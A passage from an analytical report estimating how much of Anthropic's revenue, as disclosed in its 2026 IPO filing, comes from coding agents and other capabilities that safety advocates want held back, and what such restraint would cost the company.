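# Which AI capabilities earn frontier developers their revenue, and what holding them back would cost

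## How AI developers are paid and what their revenue figures measure

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the best available level. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are the best-known companies with this as their main business. Google trains models of the same class but also sells many other products. Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023, its first year of sales, to $4.585 billion in 2025 and $11.555 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), which cites the registration statement that the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

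People who work on AI safety worry about some of the capabilities these companies sell, and want developers to slow work on them or not sell them. The cost would depend on how much revenue those capabilities bring in. No developer reports revenue by capability, so any estimate has to start from the other figures that companies publish.

### What customers pay for

Developers meter the use of their models in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Customers who build a model into their own software connect to it through an API, a software interface, and pay for each token they send and receive. *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, lists $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5, a model for complex coding and professional work. Sonnet 5.5, which is faster, costs half as much. Fable 5.1, meant for long and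 demanding projects, costs $10 and $50. Customers get a discount on input they send repeatedly (caching) and on work that can wait (batches). Customers whose agents Anthropic hosts pay a further 8 cents for each hour that a session is active.

Individuals can pay a flat monthly fee instead. Claude Pro costs $20 a month, and the Max plans, at $100 and $200, include a larger allowance of the same service. Subscribers who use up their allowance can pay for more.

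Businesses buy a seat for each employee. Anthropic's Team seats cost $20 or $25 a month, depending on how the customer pays, and premium seats cost $100 or $125. On the self-service Enterprise plan, seats start at $20 a month with a minimum of twenty, and the customer also pays API rates for whatever its staff use. The fixed charge can therefore be as low as $400 a month, but the rest of the bill rises with use.

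Many large customers buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose cloud platforms they already use, rather than directly from Anthropic, and the cloud company keeps a share of the payment. Advertising is the remaining source of revenue. OpenAI, which has more than a billion weekly users, has begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT's free tier and in Go, one of its paid plans. Anthropic shows no advertisements in Claude and has promised to keep it that way.

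### From one instruction to a bill

A coding agent is a system that plans, writes, runs and tests software with little human direction. It consists of a model and ordinary software that carries out the model's requests. Suppose a programmer tells one to fix a bug in a checkout page. The software sends the model the instruction and a description of the available tools. The model returns a request to search the code. The software runs the search, adds the results to the transcript and calls the model again. The model's next requests are to open a file, then to change a line, then to run the tests. A test fails, so the model reads the error message and tries something else. This continues until the tests pass or the agent stops trying.

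The model keeps no memory between calls, so each call must include the whole transcript so far, and the customer pays for its tokens again.

This example uses invented but plausible token counts to illustrate the effect on the bill. An agent's first call contains 10,000 input tokens, and each step adds 2,000 more, of which the model writes 500 and the other 1,500 are file contents or test results. After 40 calls, the agent has sent 1.96 million input tokens and received 20,000 output tokens. In the chat used for comparison, someone pastes in a function and asks what is wrong with it, using 1,000 input tokens, and gets a single answer of 500 tokens. The costs below use the Opus 5.5 list prices. The last column assumes that tokens the model has already seen cost a tenth of the normal input price.

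| Task | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chat answer | 1,000 | 500 | $0.014 | $0.014 |
| Agent, 40 calls | 1,960,000 | 20,000 | $8.24 | $1.50 |
| Agent, 80 calls | 7,120,000 | 40,000 | $29.28 | $4.25 |

Even with caching, the 40-call job costs about a hundred times as much as the chat. Doubling the number of calls nearly triples the cached bill, because later calls include a longer transcript. Real agents shorten their transcripts as they go, which reduces this effect but does not eliminate it.

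Few counts of this kind have been published, but agentic work clearly uses more computing than other work. Anthropic tells investors that this is true of its own products, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Sacra cites a measured case from biology in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours of searching datasets. At Opus 5.5 list prices, those tokens would cost between $840 (if all were input) and $4,200 (if all were output), before discounts.

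A developer can earn more from the same customers when they give its models longer jobs. Falling token prices can also reduce its revenue. Opus 5 cost $5 and $25 per million tokens, and its successor costs a fifth less. Anthropic estimated that price cuts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, but revenue still rose by 47%. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, expects usage to keep growing faster than prices fall. He points to Vercel, which hosts websites and resells model access. Its average token price fell 13.6% in July while spending rose 37%. Anthropic's quarterly figures are better evidence, since Vercel's cover only one reseller in one month.

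Metering has a drawback for the developer too. Companies have been surprised by bills that depend on what each programmer asks for, and Rolfes thinks Anthropic will eventually charge by the completed task instead.

### Recognized revenue and run-rate revenue

Recognized revenue is what a company records in its accounts for a period that has ended. Run-rate revenue is the revenue from a recent short period, scaled up to a year. Young companies like to quote run-rate revenue because it is much larger than recognized revenue when sales are rising.

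Anthropic calculates its revenue run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of metered sales by 13 (to cover 364 days) and adding a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. Willison (2026) reproduced this definition in May from a Reuters Breakingviews column that relied on an unnamed source. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) describes the same method, based on the company's November filing.

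Suppose a developer earns $2 million a month from subscriptions, and its metered sales are $6 million in July, $8 million in August and $10 million in September. For simplicity, each month is treated as 28 days. Recognized revenue for the quarter is $30 million, or $120 million annualized. The run rate at the end of September projects annual revenue of $154 million, which is 13 × $10 million plus 12 × $2 million. If metered sales fall back to $8 million in October, the run rate drops to $128 million, even though the company has lost no subscribers and its third-quarter accounts are unchanged.

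Anthropic's actual figures have the same kind of gap. The company gave its run rate as about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. Its recognized revenue for the quarter that ended a month earlier was $16.956 billion, which Ehsan annualizes to about $67.8 billion. The gap was proportionally wider at the end of 2025, when the run rate was $9 billion and recognized revenue for the whole year was about half that. In the Morningstar interview, Rolfes treats the run rate as a forward-looking projection, which is a common reading, but Anthropic tells investors that it is not a forecast. The company also tells them that no outsider has verified the figure, that holidays can move it, and that it may include money from customers whom Anthropic later finds to be breaking its rules.

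The estimated cost of holding a capability back depends heavily on which revenue figure is used. A tenth of the run rate is $8.1 billion a year, while a tenth of annualized third-quarter revenue is $6.8 billion. Dividing a product's run rate from one month by recognized revenue from another does not give a meaningful share.

### Gross and net

Sales through cloud platforms also make it hard to compare companies' revenue. If a customer spends $100 on Claude through a cloud company that keeps $25 (an assumed cut), Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and the $25 as an expense, which is called gross booking. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) reports that this expense falls under sales and marketing. Under net booking, the developer would report $75 in revenue and no such expense, and its profit would be the same.

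OpenAI books some of its partner sales net, counting only its own share as revenue. Patience puts that share at roughly 20% for sales through Microsoft's cloud, so $100 of customer spending there would add about $20 to OpenAI's reported revenue, while a comparable sale of Claude would add $100 to Anthropic's. Accounting rules allow both treatments. Accounting professor Francine McKenna explained in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that the treatment depends on whether the developer is the principal in the sale, controlling the customer relationship and responsible for delivering the product, or only an agent in someone else's sale.

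An unnamed source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that booking sales net of cloud partners' cuts would lower the company's revenue by about 6 to 10%. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then above $65 billion and OpenAI's above $40 billion, so the adjustment would have closed only a small part of the gap. The percentage is a rough estimate, since it comes from one anonymous source and predates the public filing. Revenue booked before subtracting the partner's cut also overstates the cost of restraint, meaning a developer's choice not to build, improve or sell a capability because of its risks. If Anthropic gives up $100 of sales through a cloud partner, it also stops paying the partner's cut, so it loses less than $100.

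### Four ways to divide the same money

A developer's total revenue can be split by payment method, type of customer, product or capability. Payment methods divide it into consumption-based revenue, which varies with metered use, and subscription revenue, the fixed fees for personal plans and business seats. Industry reports often mix up these splits. Patience attributes about 80% of Anthropic's revenue to enterprise customers, and Sacra classes 79% as consumption-based. The two figures are close but measure different things. A law firm on flat-fee Team seats is a business customer paying a subscription, while a hobbyist with an API account is an individual paying by the token. Rolfes adds revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to revenue from enterprise customers to get "more than half" of the total, but also mentions that enterprises are among Claude Code's paying users, so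 the sum counts some revenue twice.

AI developers' revenue is usually divided by payment method, customer type or product, but none of these divisions shows how much each capability earns. For example, suppose a programmer pays $100 a month for a Max plan and uses Claude Code every working day. The $100 is subscription revenue by payment method and consumer revenue by customer type, even though the work is professional. It is harder to assign to a product, because the same fee covers ordinary chat and office tasks. Anthropic would need a rule for dividing it. A rule based on tokens would assign nearly all of it to Claude Code, but a rule based on hours of use might not.

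The accounts record the programmer's $100 in the same way whichever capabilities the programmer uses. The programmer might ask for small fixes and read every line, leave the agent working overnight, use it to train their own language models, or have it test a client's network for ways in.

Metered API revenue also includes simple uses that would not worry a safety advocate. A retailer that pays by the token for a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries is counted as a business customer with metered API use, the same category as customers doing serious agent work. Metered revenue is therefore at best a rough proxy for revenue from agents.

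The shares attributed to each capability also don't add up to 100%, because the same work can use several capabilities. If an agent spends a night improving the code that trains a model, all of its tokens count as coding, as long unattended work and as AI research.

### The capabilities in dispute

Safety advocates most often ask to slow three capabilities. The first is long unattended agent work, in which an AI works for hours or days without a person checking it, so a mistake or harmful action can have large effects before anyone sees it. The second is automated AI research, the use of AI to do the engineering and experiments that produce better AI. Advocates fear that AI would then improve faster than people can learn to test and control it. The third is hacking, or finding and exploiting flaws in software, which is as useful to attackers as to the defenders who pay for it.

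The cost of holding back a capability depends on its share of revenue, because a developer's largest bills do not shrink when its sales do. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts the company's enormous computing commitments with customers who are free to leave at any time. According to EconoTimes, about $70.7 billion of those commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and some of the contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. That sum is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic could survive a bad year because it has investors' cash to draw on. Still, giving up a capability that brings in 40% of revenue would put its computing plans in doubt, whereas giving up one that brings in 2% would be an ordinary business decision.

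The share is only a starting point for estimating revenue at risk, which is the revenue a developer would lose from a given restraint after customers have adjusted. Some customers would keep paying and accept shorter jobs. Others would move all their business to a rival, including work that raised no objections. Companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models appear.

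Automated AI research fits the scheme worst, since its main buyer is the developer itself. Anthropic warned investors in November that it may "imminently" reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the original filing as making this the core of the business plan, with the company holding that it will lose to its rivals unless AI helps to build its own successors (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If he is right, most of the capability's commercial value lies in models that Anthropic has not yet sold, and no breakdown of current revenue would include it.

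## Anthropic's stock-market filing: metered use and subscriptions

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement describing its business, accounts and risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, gave outsiders their first detailed look at the company's finances, but its accounts ran only to the end of June. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added the third quarter. Rijo points out that the quarterly accounts for 2026 are unaudited.

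The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, declared the statement effective on November 18, and Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share the same day. The shares closed their first day of trading just above $97, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). News reports put the sale at $81.3 billion, which left out the underwriting banks' option to buy more shares. The banks used that option in full, as Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20, bringing the sale to 1.127 billion shares and about $93.5 billion. Roughly $2 billion of this went to existing shareholders who were selling, and Anthropic received the rest, before fees.

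### Revenue, compute and operating results by quarter

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.585 billion in 2025 and $33.242 billion in the first nine months of 2026. About $2.0 billion of the 2025 total came in the last three months. The table compares revenue with spending on compute (the computing capacity that trains and runs the models) for each quarter of 2026. The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including research, before gains or losses on financing.

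| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Compute spending | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.731 billion | 132% | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | –$1.67 billion |
| Second | $11.555 billion | 144% | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$0.97 billion |
| Third | $16.956 billion | 47% | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | –$0.57 billion |

The first quarter's compute spending and operating result come from subtracting the later quarters from Anthropic's totals for longer periods. That quarter's growth rate depends on a similar subtraction for the end of 2025.

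*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned only about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in early 2025. That spending covers training future models as well as answering customers' requests, so the ratio is not a profit margin on sales. A developer could raise the ratio for a while by training less.

Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute that it rented at short notice, at prices well above those in its long contracts. The $5.0 billion is the full cost of that capacity, so long contracts would have saved only part of it. The company also booked $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' charitable donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's published adjusted margin,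 which excludes the donation charges and pay in shares, fell from 19% of revenue in the second quarter to 15% in the third.

The loss that made headlines was much larger, at $23.3 billion for the third quarter alone. Nearly all of it reflects an accounting rule for notes that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's estimated value rose, so did the value of the shares it would owe, and it had to record the increase as a loss even though no money left the company. According to Sacra, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the nine months.

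### What the two revenue categories contain

Consumption-based revenue was $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of the total, and subscription revenue was $6.9 billion, or 21%. Kahn puts consumption-based revenue for the first half of the year at $13.1 billion, which leaves about $13.2 billion for the third quarter. Customers therefore spent about as much on metered use in those three months as in the previous six. Subscription revenue grew slightly faster, from about $3.2 billion in the first half to $3.7 billion in the third quarter. Cuts in token prices may explain part of the difference, since they reduce metered bills but not flat fees.

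The metered category covers API use (including sales through cloud platforms), the usage that large companies pay for on top of their seats, and the hourly charge for hosted agents. Much of this use is for programming, and much is for other work. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software to lawyers, buys model access to run its product. According to Sacra, the accounting firm PwC has used Claude to cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days.

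Subscriptions include the fees of programmers who run Claude Code on a Pro or Max plan. The share of revenue that comes from coding could therefore be higher or lower than 79%. If nearly all metered work were coding, adding coding subscribers would bring the share above 79%. If half of the metered work were coding, the share would be between 40% and 61%, depending on how much subscription revenue comes from coding.

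Subscription revenue is not all consumer revenue either, because it includes business seats and personal plans that people use for work. Kahn describes metered revenue as coming from enterprise customers and contrasts it with individual subscriptions. This is roughly right for the largest accounts but omits subscribers who are businesses or who use personal plans for work.

A limit on agents would reduce metered revenue sooner than subscription revenue. Suppose Anthropic stopped its agents after one hour and asked a person to approve any further work. A metered customer who used to run them overnight would pay less from the first day. A Max subscriber who did the same would still owe $200 at the end of the month, and Anthropic would spend less on serving them. It would lose revenue from that subscriber only if they cancelled or moved to a cheaper plan. Metered revenue is therefore more exposed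 to this kind of limit than its 79% share suggests, at least in the first months.

### Who pays

More than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September 30, 2026, up from 950 a year earlier (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of Anthropic's revenue for the period.

Within the group, more than 1,900 customers paid at least $1 million and about 250 paid at least $10 million. If every customer had paid only the minimum for its tier, the group would have brought in a little over $5 billion. It brought in five times that, so much of the money must come from accounts far above the thresholds. The five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $8.3 billion. They averaged about $1.7 billion each, although none exceeded 10% of the total.

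The top five customers' share of revenue is falling. Customers outside the top five generated 79% of revenue in the third quarter, leaving 21% for the top five. This implies that the top five's share was closer to 29% in the first half, if the same five led throughout. Even so, if one of them moved its work elsewhere, it could cost Anthropic as much as a fairly serious restraint. Some customers do leave. Sacra, citing Forbes, notes that Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

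The remaining 26% of revenue, about $9.2 billion, came from roughly 40 million smaller customers. They paid an average of around $230 a year, slightly less than the price of twelve months of Claude Pro. They ranged from students who subscribed for one term to start-ups with bills of $90,000.

Sales through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, or about $7.8 billion. The three companies also accounted for 58% of the money Anthropic was waiting to collect, according to Lorica. Anthropic evidently does not count them as the customers for these sales. If it did, at least one of them would almost certainly account for more than 10% of revenue.

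The 48% also helps estimate roughly how much the cloud companies keep. The unnamed source told Axios that booking cloud sales net of the cloud companies' cut would reduce Anthropic's revenue by 6 to 10%. Spread over 48% of revenue, that implies an average cut of 12 to 21 cents per dollar. If a restraint drove away $1 billion of cloud sales, Anthropic would lose between $790 million and $880 million after the cut.

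Cloud marketplaces also make it easier for customers to switch models. Google offers its own Gemini models on the same platform as Claude, so a customer there who is unhappy with a new limit can try a competing model without finding a new supplier. Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, resell its models and rent it computing capacity, so they have some reason to want Claude to sell.

### Net revenue retention of 900%

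Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%. The measure compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year ago, and excludes anyone who has joined since. For example, a company might have had three customers last year, each paying $100. If one now pays $2,400, another pays $300 and the third has left, the group's spending has risen from $300 to $2,700. Retention is 900%, even though the company has lost a third of those customers.

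For an ordinary software company, a result well above 100% is good. Lorica explains that Anthropic's is so high because its customers started small. A bank might have paid for one team's trial in the summer of 2025 and for thousands of employees a year later.

The figure also suggests that most of the growth came from existing customers. Assuming it compares one third quarter with the next and covers all customers, those who brought in $1.382 billion in the third quarter of 2025 brought in about $12.4 billion a year later, or 73% of third-quarter revenue in 2026. New customers would account for the other 27%.

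Most of the growth would then have come from customers who gave Claude more work, whether by adding staff, starting new projects or handing over longer jobs. The retention figure does not separate these. A limit on long unattended work would slow growth from longer jobs but might hardly affect growth from added staff. Retention must fall sharply whatever Anthropic decides about safety, because another year at 900% would mean more than $150 billion of revenue in a single quarter from current customers alone. A lower figure next year will therefore not be evidence that restraint has driven customers away.

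### Dependence on new models

More than 80% of third-quarter revenue, or at least $13.6 billion, came from models that Anthropic had released in the preceding six months. Customers move to new models quickly, and Lorica concludes that the company cannot easily slow development. Lorica thinks cutting research might improve margins for a time but could give competitors an opportunity.

The 80% is not the amount Anthropic would have lost by releasing nothing, because many customers would have carried on with the older models. It would have lost the customers who left for a better rival and the extra work that only the new models made worthwhile. If demand for the older models had grown just as fast, that loss would have been close to zero. If the new models were responsible for all growth since the first quarter, revenue would have stayed at $4.7 billion a quarter, and Anthropic would have missed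 out on $12.2 billion, or 72% of what it earned. The loss could have been larger still if many existing customers had left, so the range is too wide to say much about the likely loss.

The third quarter of 2026 offers some evidence of what happens when a developer falls slightly behind. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models were weaker relative to OpenAI's that quarter, citing dislike of three successive Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Growth fell from 144% to 47%, but model quality doesn't explain the whole slowdown. Price cuts contributed, and Mowshowitz passes on the claim that summer holidays reduce use. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so customers did not leave in large numbers over one disappointing quarter. This is weak evidence of how they would behave if Anthropic's best model were a year behind.

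The cost also depends on the kind of restraint. A developer that delays a whole generation of models puts the 80% at risk. One that releases the new model on time but limits its ability to hack, or to work for days unattended, still has a new model to sell, and customers who wanted it for other uses have no reason to leave. Safety advocates who want the whole frontier to move more slowly are asking for the first kind, which costs more. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an arrangement that covered its competitors.

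### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

Anthropic told investors that customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7% of revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. It warned that stricter enforcement might reduce revenue and growth, but gave no date or amount. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) stresses that the range is not a forecast of lost business.

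This estimate is the filing's closest measure of the revenue Anthropic would lose by refusing customers, since it covers conduct Anthropic has already decided it does not want. It is still a poor measure of dangerous use. Usage policies forbid harmful activities, but commercial terms cover matters such as who may buy and resell the service, so everything paid by a firm that resold access without permission would count, even if its users did nothing harmful. The estimate also appears to include what flagged customers paid for harmless use. Both features inflate it as an estimate of harmful use, though it also leaves out violators Anthropic has not caught, which lowers it.

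Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the nine months was about $4.2 billion. If the company had turned away every flagged customer on January 1 and its costs had stayed the same, that profit would have fallen to between $1.8 billion and $2.5 billion, a drop it could have afforded. In practice, some costs would also have fallen, and some of the customers might have changed their behavior and stayed.

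### Commitments that do not shrink with sales

By November 10, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, almost all for compute and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes. The total a week earlier was $895.4 billion. Anthropic expects to incur about half of it by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Tully examined seven of the contracts, worth a combined $630 billion, and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that amount.

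At the end of September, customer contracts guaranteed Anthropic $13.8 billion of future revenue, about a fifth of its compute bill for the following year alone. The guaranteed amount was $10.8 billion in June, and it is growing partly because Anthropic offers cheaper tokens to customers who sign for several years and promise a minimum spend.

Anthropic arranges its long-term compute 12 to 18 months before the capacity becomes available. A restraint adopted today would leave it paying for machines it ordered expecting faster growth. This is the best financial argument against sudden restraint, but it is weaker against restraint planned 18 months ahead.

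It is also weaker while capacity is scarce. Anthropic rents expensive short-term compute when customers and researchers need more than its long contracts supply. If a limit on agents reduced demand, the company could let some of those rentals lapse or give the freed capacity to its researchers. The saving depends on what it costs to serve customers. Kahn puts that cost at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, which would mean that most lost revenue is lost profit. But Kahn's figure for research computing in the same period is larger than the entire compute bill that Sacra's numbers imply, so the 15-cent figure may be wrong too.

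Anthropic has a large financial cushion. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale added about $91.6 billion before fees. Outside shareholders also have limited power to make it sell something its leaders consider dangerous. The company is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh its investors' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements allow Anthropic to hold back dangerous capabilities but don't require it to, and it would still have to pay its compute bills if it did.

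### What the filing leaves out

Anthropic does not report revenue by product. Its accounts have no separate lines for Claude Code, Cowork (its agent for office work), chat or Claude Security (which searches a company's code for vulnerabilities). Sacra notes that scientific research, another product area, also has no separate revenue figure.

Investors also cannot tell how much of the $26.3 billion that customers paid for metered use was for jobs that ran for more than an hour without human attention, or for work that a hacker would find useful. The filing does not separate the 5 to 7% from rule-breakers into dangerous conduct and commercial breaches, although Anthropic must have some record of why it flagged each customer. Publishing that split would require no new accounting and would show what the company's existing limits cost.

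## Claude Code: what one coding agent earns

Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent, as a research preview in February 2025. The company told investors that the product "shifted the market's understanding of what an AI system could do" (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Its main example came from NASA, whose engineers used Claude Code to plan and write navigation commands for the Perseverance rover's first AI-planned drive on Mars.

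Anthropic has given three revenue run rates for Claude Code: about $500 million in September 2025, $1 billion in November, and $2.5 billion by February 2026. *Meet the father of Claude*, from inter.capital, reports the last two.

| Date | Claude Code run rate | Anthropic's total run rate | Claude Code's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | About $0.5 billion | Over $5 billion (August) | About 10% |
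| November 2025 | $1 billion | $9 billion (end of December) | About 11% |
| February 2026 | Over $2.5 billion | About $14 billion | About 18% |

The November row compares Claude Code's run rate in November with Anthropic's total in December. That total was still rising, so Claude Code's share in November was probably a little above 11%. Between September and February, Claude Code's run rate rose fivefold, while that of everything else Anthropic sold grew about two and a half times.

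Anthropic appears not to have published a newer figure. In June, PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) still used the $2.5 billion figure, and Harrison Rolfes used it again in the Morningstar interview later in the year. Sacra's profile of the company, updated after the third-quarter accounts came out, gives no revenue figure for Claude Code. Anthropic's total run rate has grown almost sixfold since February, so any current figure for Claude Code is an estimate.

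If Claude Code kept its 18% share, its run rate at the end of October was about $14.5 billion. It may have been higher, because over the winter Claude Code added $1.5 billion while the company added $5 billion, which makes its share of the growth 30%. If it kept that share of the growth, it would have reached about $22.6 billion by the end of October, or 28% of the total. The 30% is on the high side because the $5 billion leaves out any growth in Anthropic's total between November and the end of December.

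Prices have changed in both directions since February. Willison writes in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that both companies released new models at higher API prices in April and took steps to hold business customers to those prices, after earlier giving extreme discounts. A programmer whose employer lost such a discount would have brought the AI company more revenue for the same work.

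The work became cheaper later in the year. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. The list price fell by only a fifth, so the new model must use about a quarter fewer tokens on a typical task, assuming customers cache as much as before. Customers would have to give it two-thirds more tasks to keep Anthropic's revenue level. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, expects competing models to become more alike and the premium for the newest ones to shrink sharply. In the third quarter, at least, customers' extra use outweighed the price cuts.

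### Why estimates run from 8% to 60%

Published estimates of Claude Code's share of Anthropic's revenue range from about 8% to 60%. The low figure divides Claude Code's February run rate of $2.5 billion by Anthropic's total run rate in April, which had reached $30 billion. This assumes that Claude Code's revenue didn't grow in those two months while the rest of Anthropic's revenue more than doubled, and the error grows each time the February figure is divided by a newer, higher total.

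| Anthropic's total run rate | $2.5 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|
| $14 billion (February 2026) | 18% |
| $30 billion (April) | 8% |
| $47 billion (late May) | 5% |
| $81 billion (end of October) | 3% |

Only the 18% compares two figures from the same month.

The high figure, 50% to 60% of Anthropic's revenue, appears in AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO*, which cites unnamed reporting from the spring. The same article puts Claude Code at $2.5 billion out of $14 billion in February. A 50% to 60% share of May's $47 billion would be $23.5 billion to $28.2 billion, so Claude Code would have had to grow nine- to elevenfold in three months, after growing two and a half times in the three months before. This is not impossible, since Anthropic's total more than tripled from February to May. It seems more likely that people repeated an estimate for all of Anthropic's coding revenue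 as if it were for Claude Code alone.

Several accounts name coding as a main cause of Anthropic's growth without measuring its contribution. Patience credits the rise from $9 billion to $47 billion mainly to enterprise adoption and Claude Code. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* credits business demand for Claude's coding abilities, and Rolfes calls Claude Code the biggest catalyst. All of this could be true whether Claude Code brings in a quarter of revenue or half.

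### Coding revenue outside Claude Code

Anthropic also earns money from coding outside Claude Code. Cursor, an AI code editor, buys access to Claude through the API and offers it to its own users. Some businesses build private coding agents on the same API, and many people paste code into an ordinary chat. Claude Security is arguably also a coding product, since it proposes fixes for the vulnerabilities it finds.

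Suppose two programmers have Claude fix the same bug, one through Claude Code and the other through Cursor. If both jobs use the same number of tokens at the same API price, Anthropic earns the same from each, but only the first adds to Claude Code's revenue. If the Cursor user later switches to Claude Code, Claude Code's revenue rises but Anthropic's total coding revenue doesn't change. Some of Claude Code's growth may have replaced API sales to competing tools such as Cursor.

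Anthropic does not publish its API sales to other coding tools, but they could be large. Five customers together pay a quarter of its revenue. If two of them were coding tools that each paid the average for the group, those two alone would account for 10% of revenue.

Some of Claude Code's revenue comes from work other than coding. Sacra notes that people also use it to write documentation, analyze data and create files. The reported run rates also depend on how Anthropic divides the fees of subscribers who use both Claude Code and chat.

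Coding also leads to other sales. Anthropic told investors that Claude has spread largely through software developers and other professionals who started using it themselves and then pressed their employers to buy it. GeekPark's *I Read the Prospectus and Finally Know Why Anthropic Doesn't Care About Users* (2026), an article in Chinese, adds that Anthropic worries about a rival with a stronger consumer business winning these people first. If holding back coding capabilities sent programmers to another developer, Anthropic could also lose some later sales of chat and office agents to their employers. Coding may therefore matter more to the company than its share of current revenue suggests, although nobody has estimated the size of this effect.

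GeekPark also reports that Anthropic excludes Pro and Max subscribers from its 900% net revenue retention, reasoning that a fixed fee cannot show whether a customer is using more or less. The measure therefore leaves out a programmer's personal plan but includes a business account that the programmer persuades an employer to open, once that account is a year old. The estimate that existing customers account for 73% of third-quarter revenue is therefore too high, because it applies the 900% to all of the previous year's revenue, including subscriptions.

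### What coders and non-coders spend

Anthropic gave investors one direct comparison of spending by users with and without Claude Code. In the third quarter of 2026, Claude Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average, according to GeekPark. The top 5% of Claude Enterprise users on Claude Code spent about 20 times as much, which would be up to $1,500 a month.

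Retellings differ on whether the comparison is between users or customers, which matters because Anthropic counts a whole organization as one customer. GeekPark and Rijo both refer to users, and Anthropic's prices support that reading. The self-service Enterprise plan costs at least $400 a month, so organizations on it could not average less than $75.

The multiple of 20 applies only to the top 5%, but a summary at the top of GeekPark's article applies it to everyone in a business who uses Claude Code. The average Claude Code user presumably spends much less than $1,500. AI Tool Briefing puts API spending at large customers at $500 to $2,000 a month per engineer, which is roughly comparable to the heavy users' bills but may describe companies that use agents unusually heavily.

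The top 5% of coders each spend about 20 times as much as a non-coder, so together they spend about as much as a group of non-coders the size of the whole coding group. For example, if non-coders spend $75 a month each and the top 5% of coders spend $1,500 each, then in a company with 500 coders and 500 non-coders, the top 25 coders would spend $37,500 a month, the same as all the non-coders together. The spending of the other 95% of coders is unknown. The table uses the same rates for an invented company with 1,000 Enterprise users to show how much that unknown spending matters.

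| Coders among 1,000 users | Monthly spending by each of the other coders | All coders' share of spending | Top 5% of coders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $75 | 33% | 17% |
| 200 | $300 | 55% | 11% |
| 500 | $75 | 66% | 34% |
| 500 | $300 | 83% | 17% |

In every case, coders account for a larger share of spending than of users. The heaviest-spending coders make up 1% to 2.5% of the company's users but account for between a tenth and a third of total spending. A limit on long unattended work would be most likely to affect them. However, some of them may spend that much by running hundreds of short jobs, and Anthropic would lose little of their spending if it limited the length of a job.

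The comparison covers only Claude Enterprise and leaves out companies that build Claude into their own products. Those companies include some of Anthropic's largest sources of coding revenue, as well as firms in law and customer service that buy no coding.

### Coding's share of use

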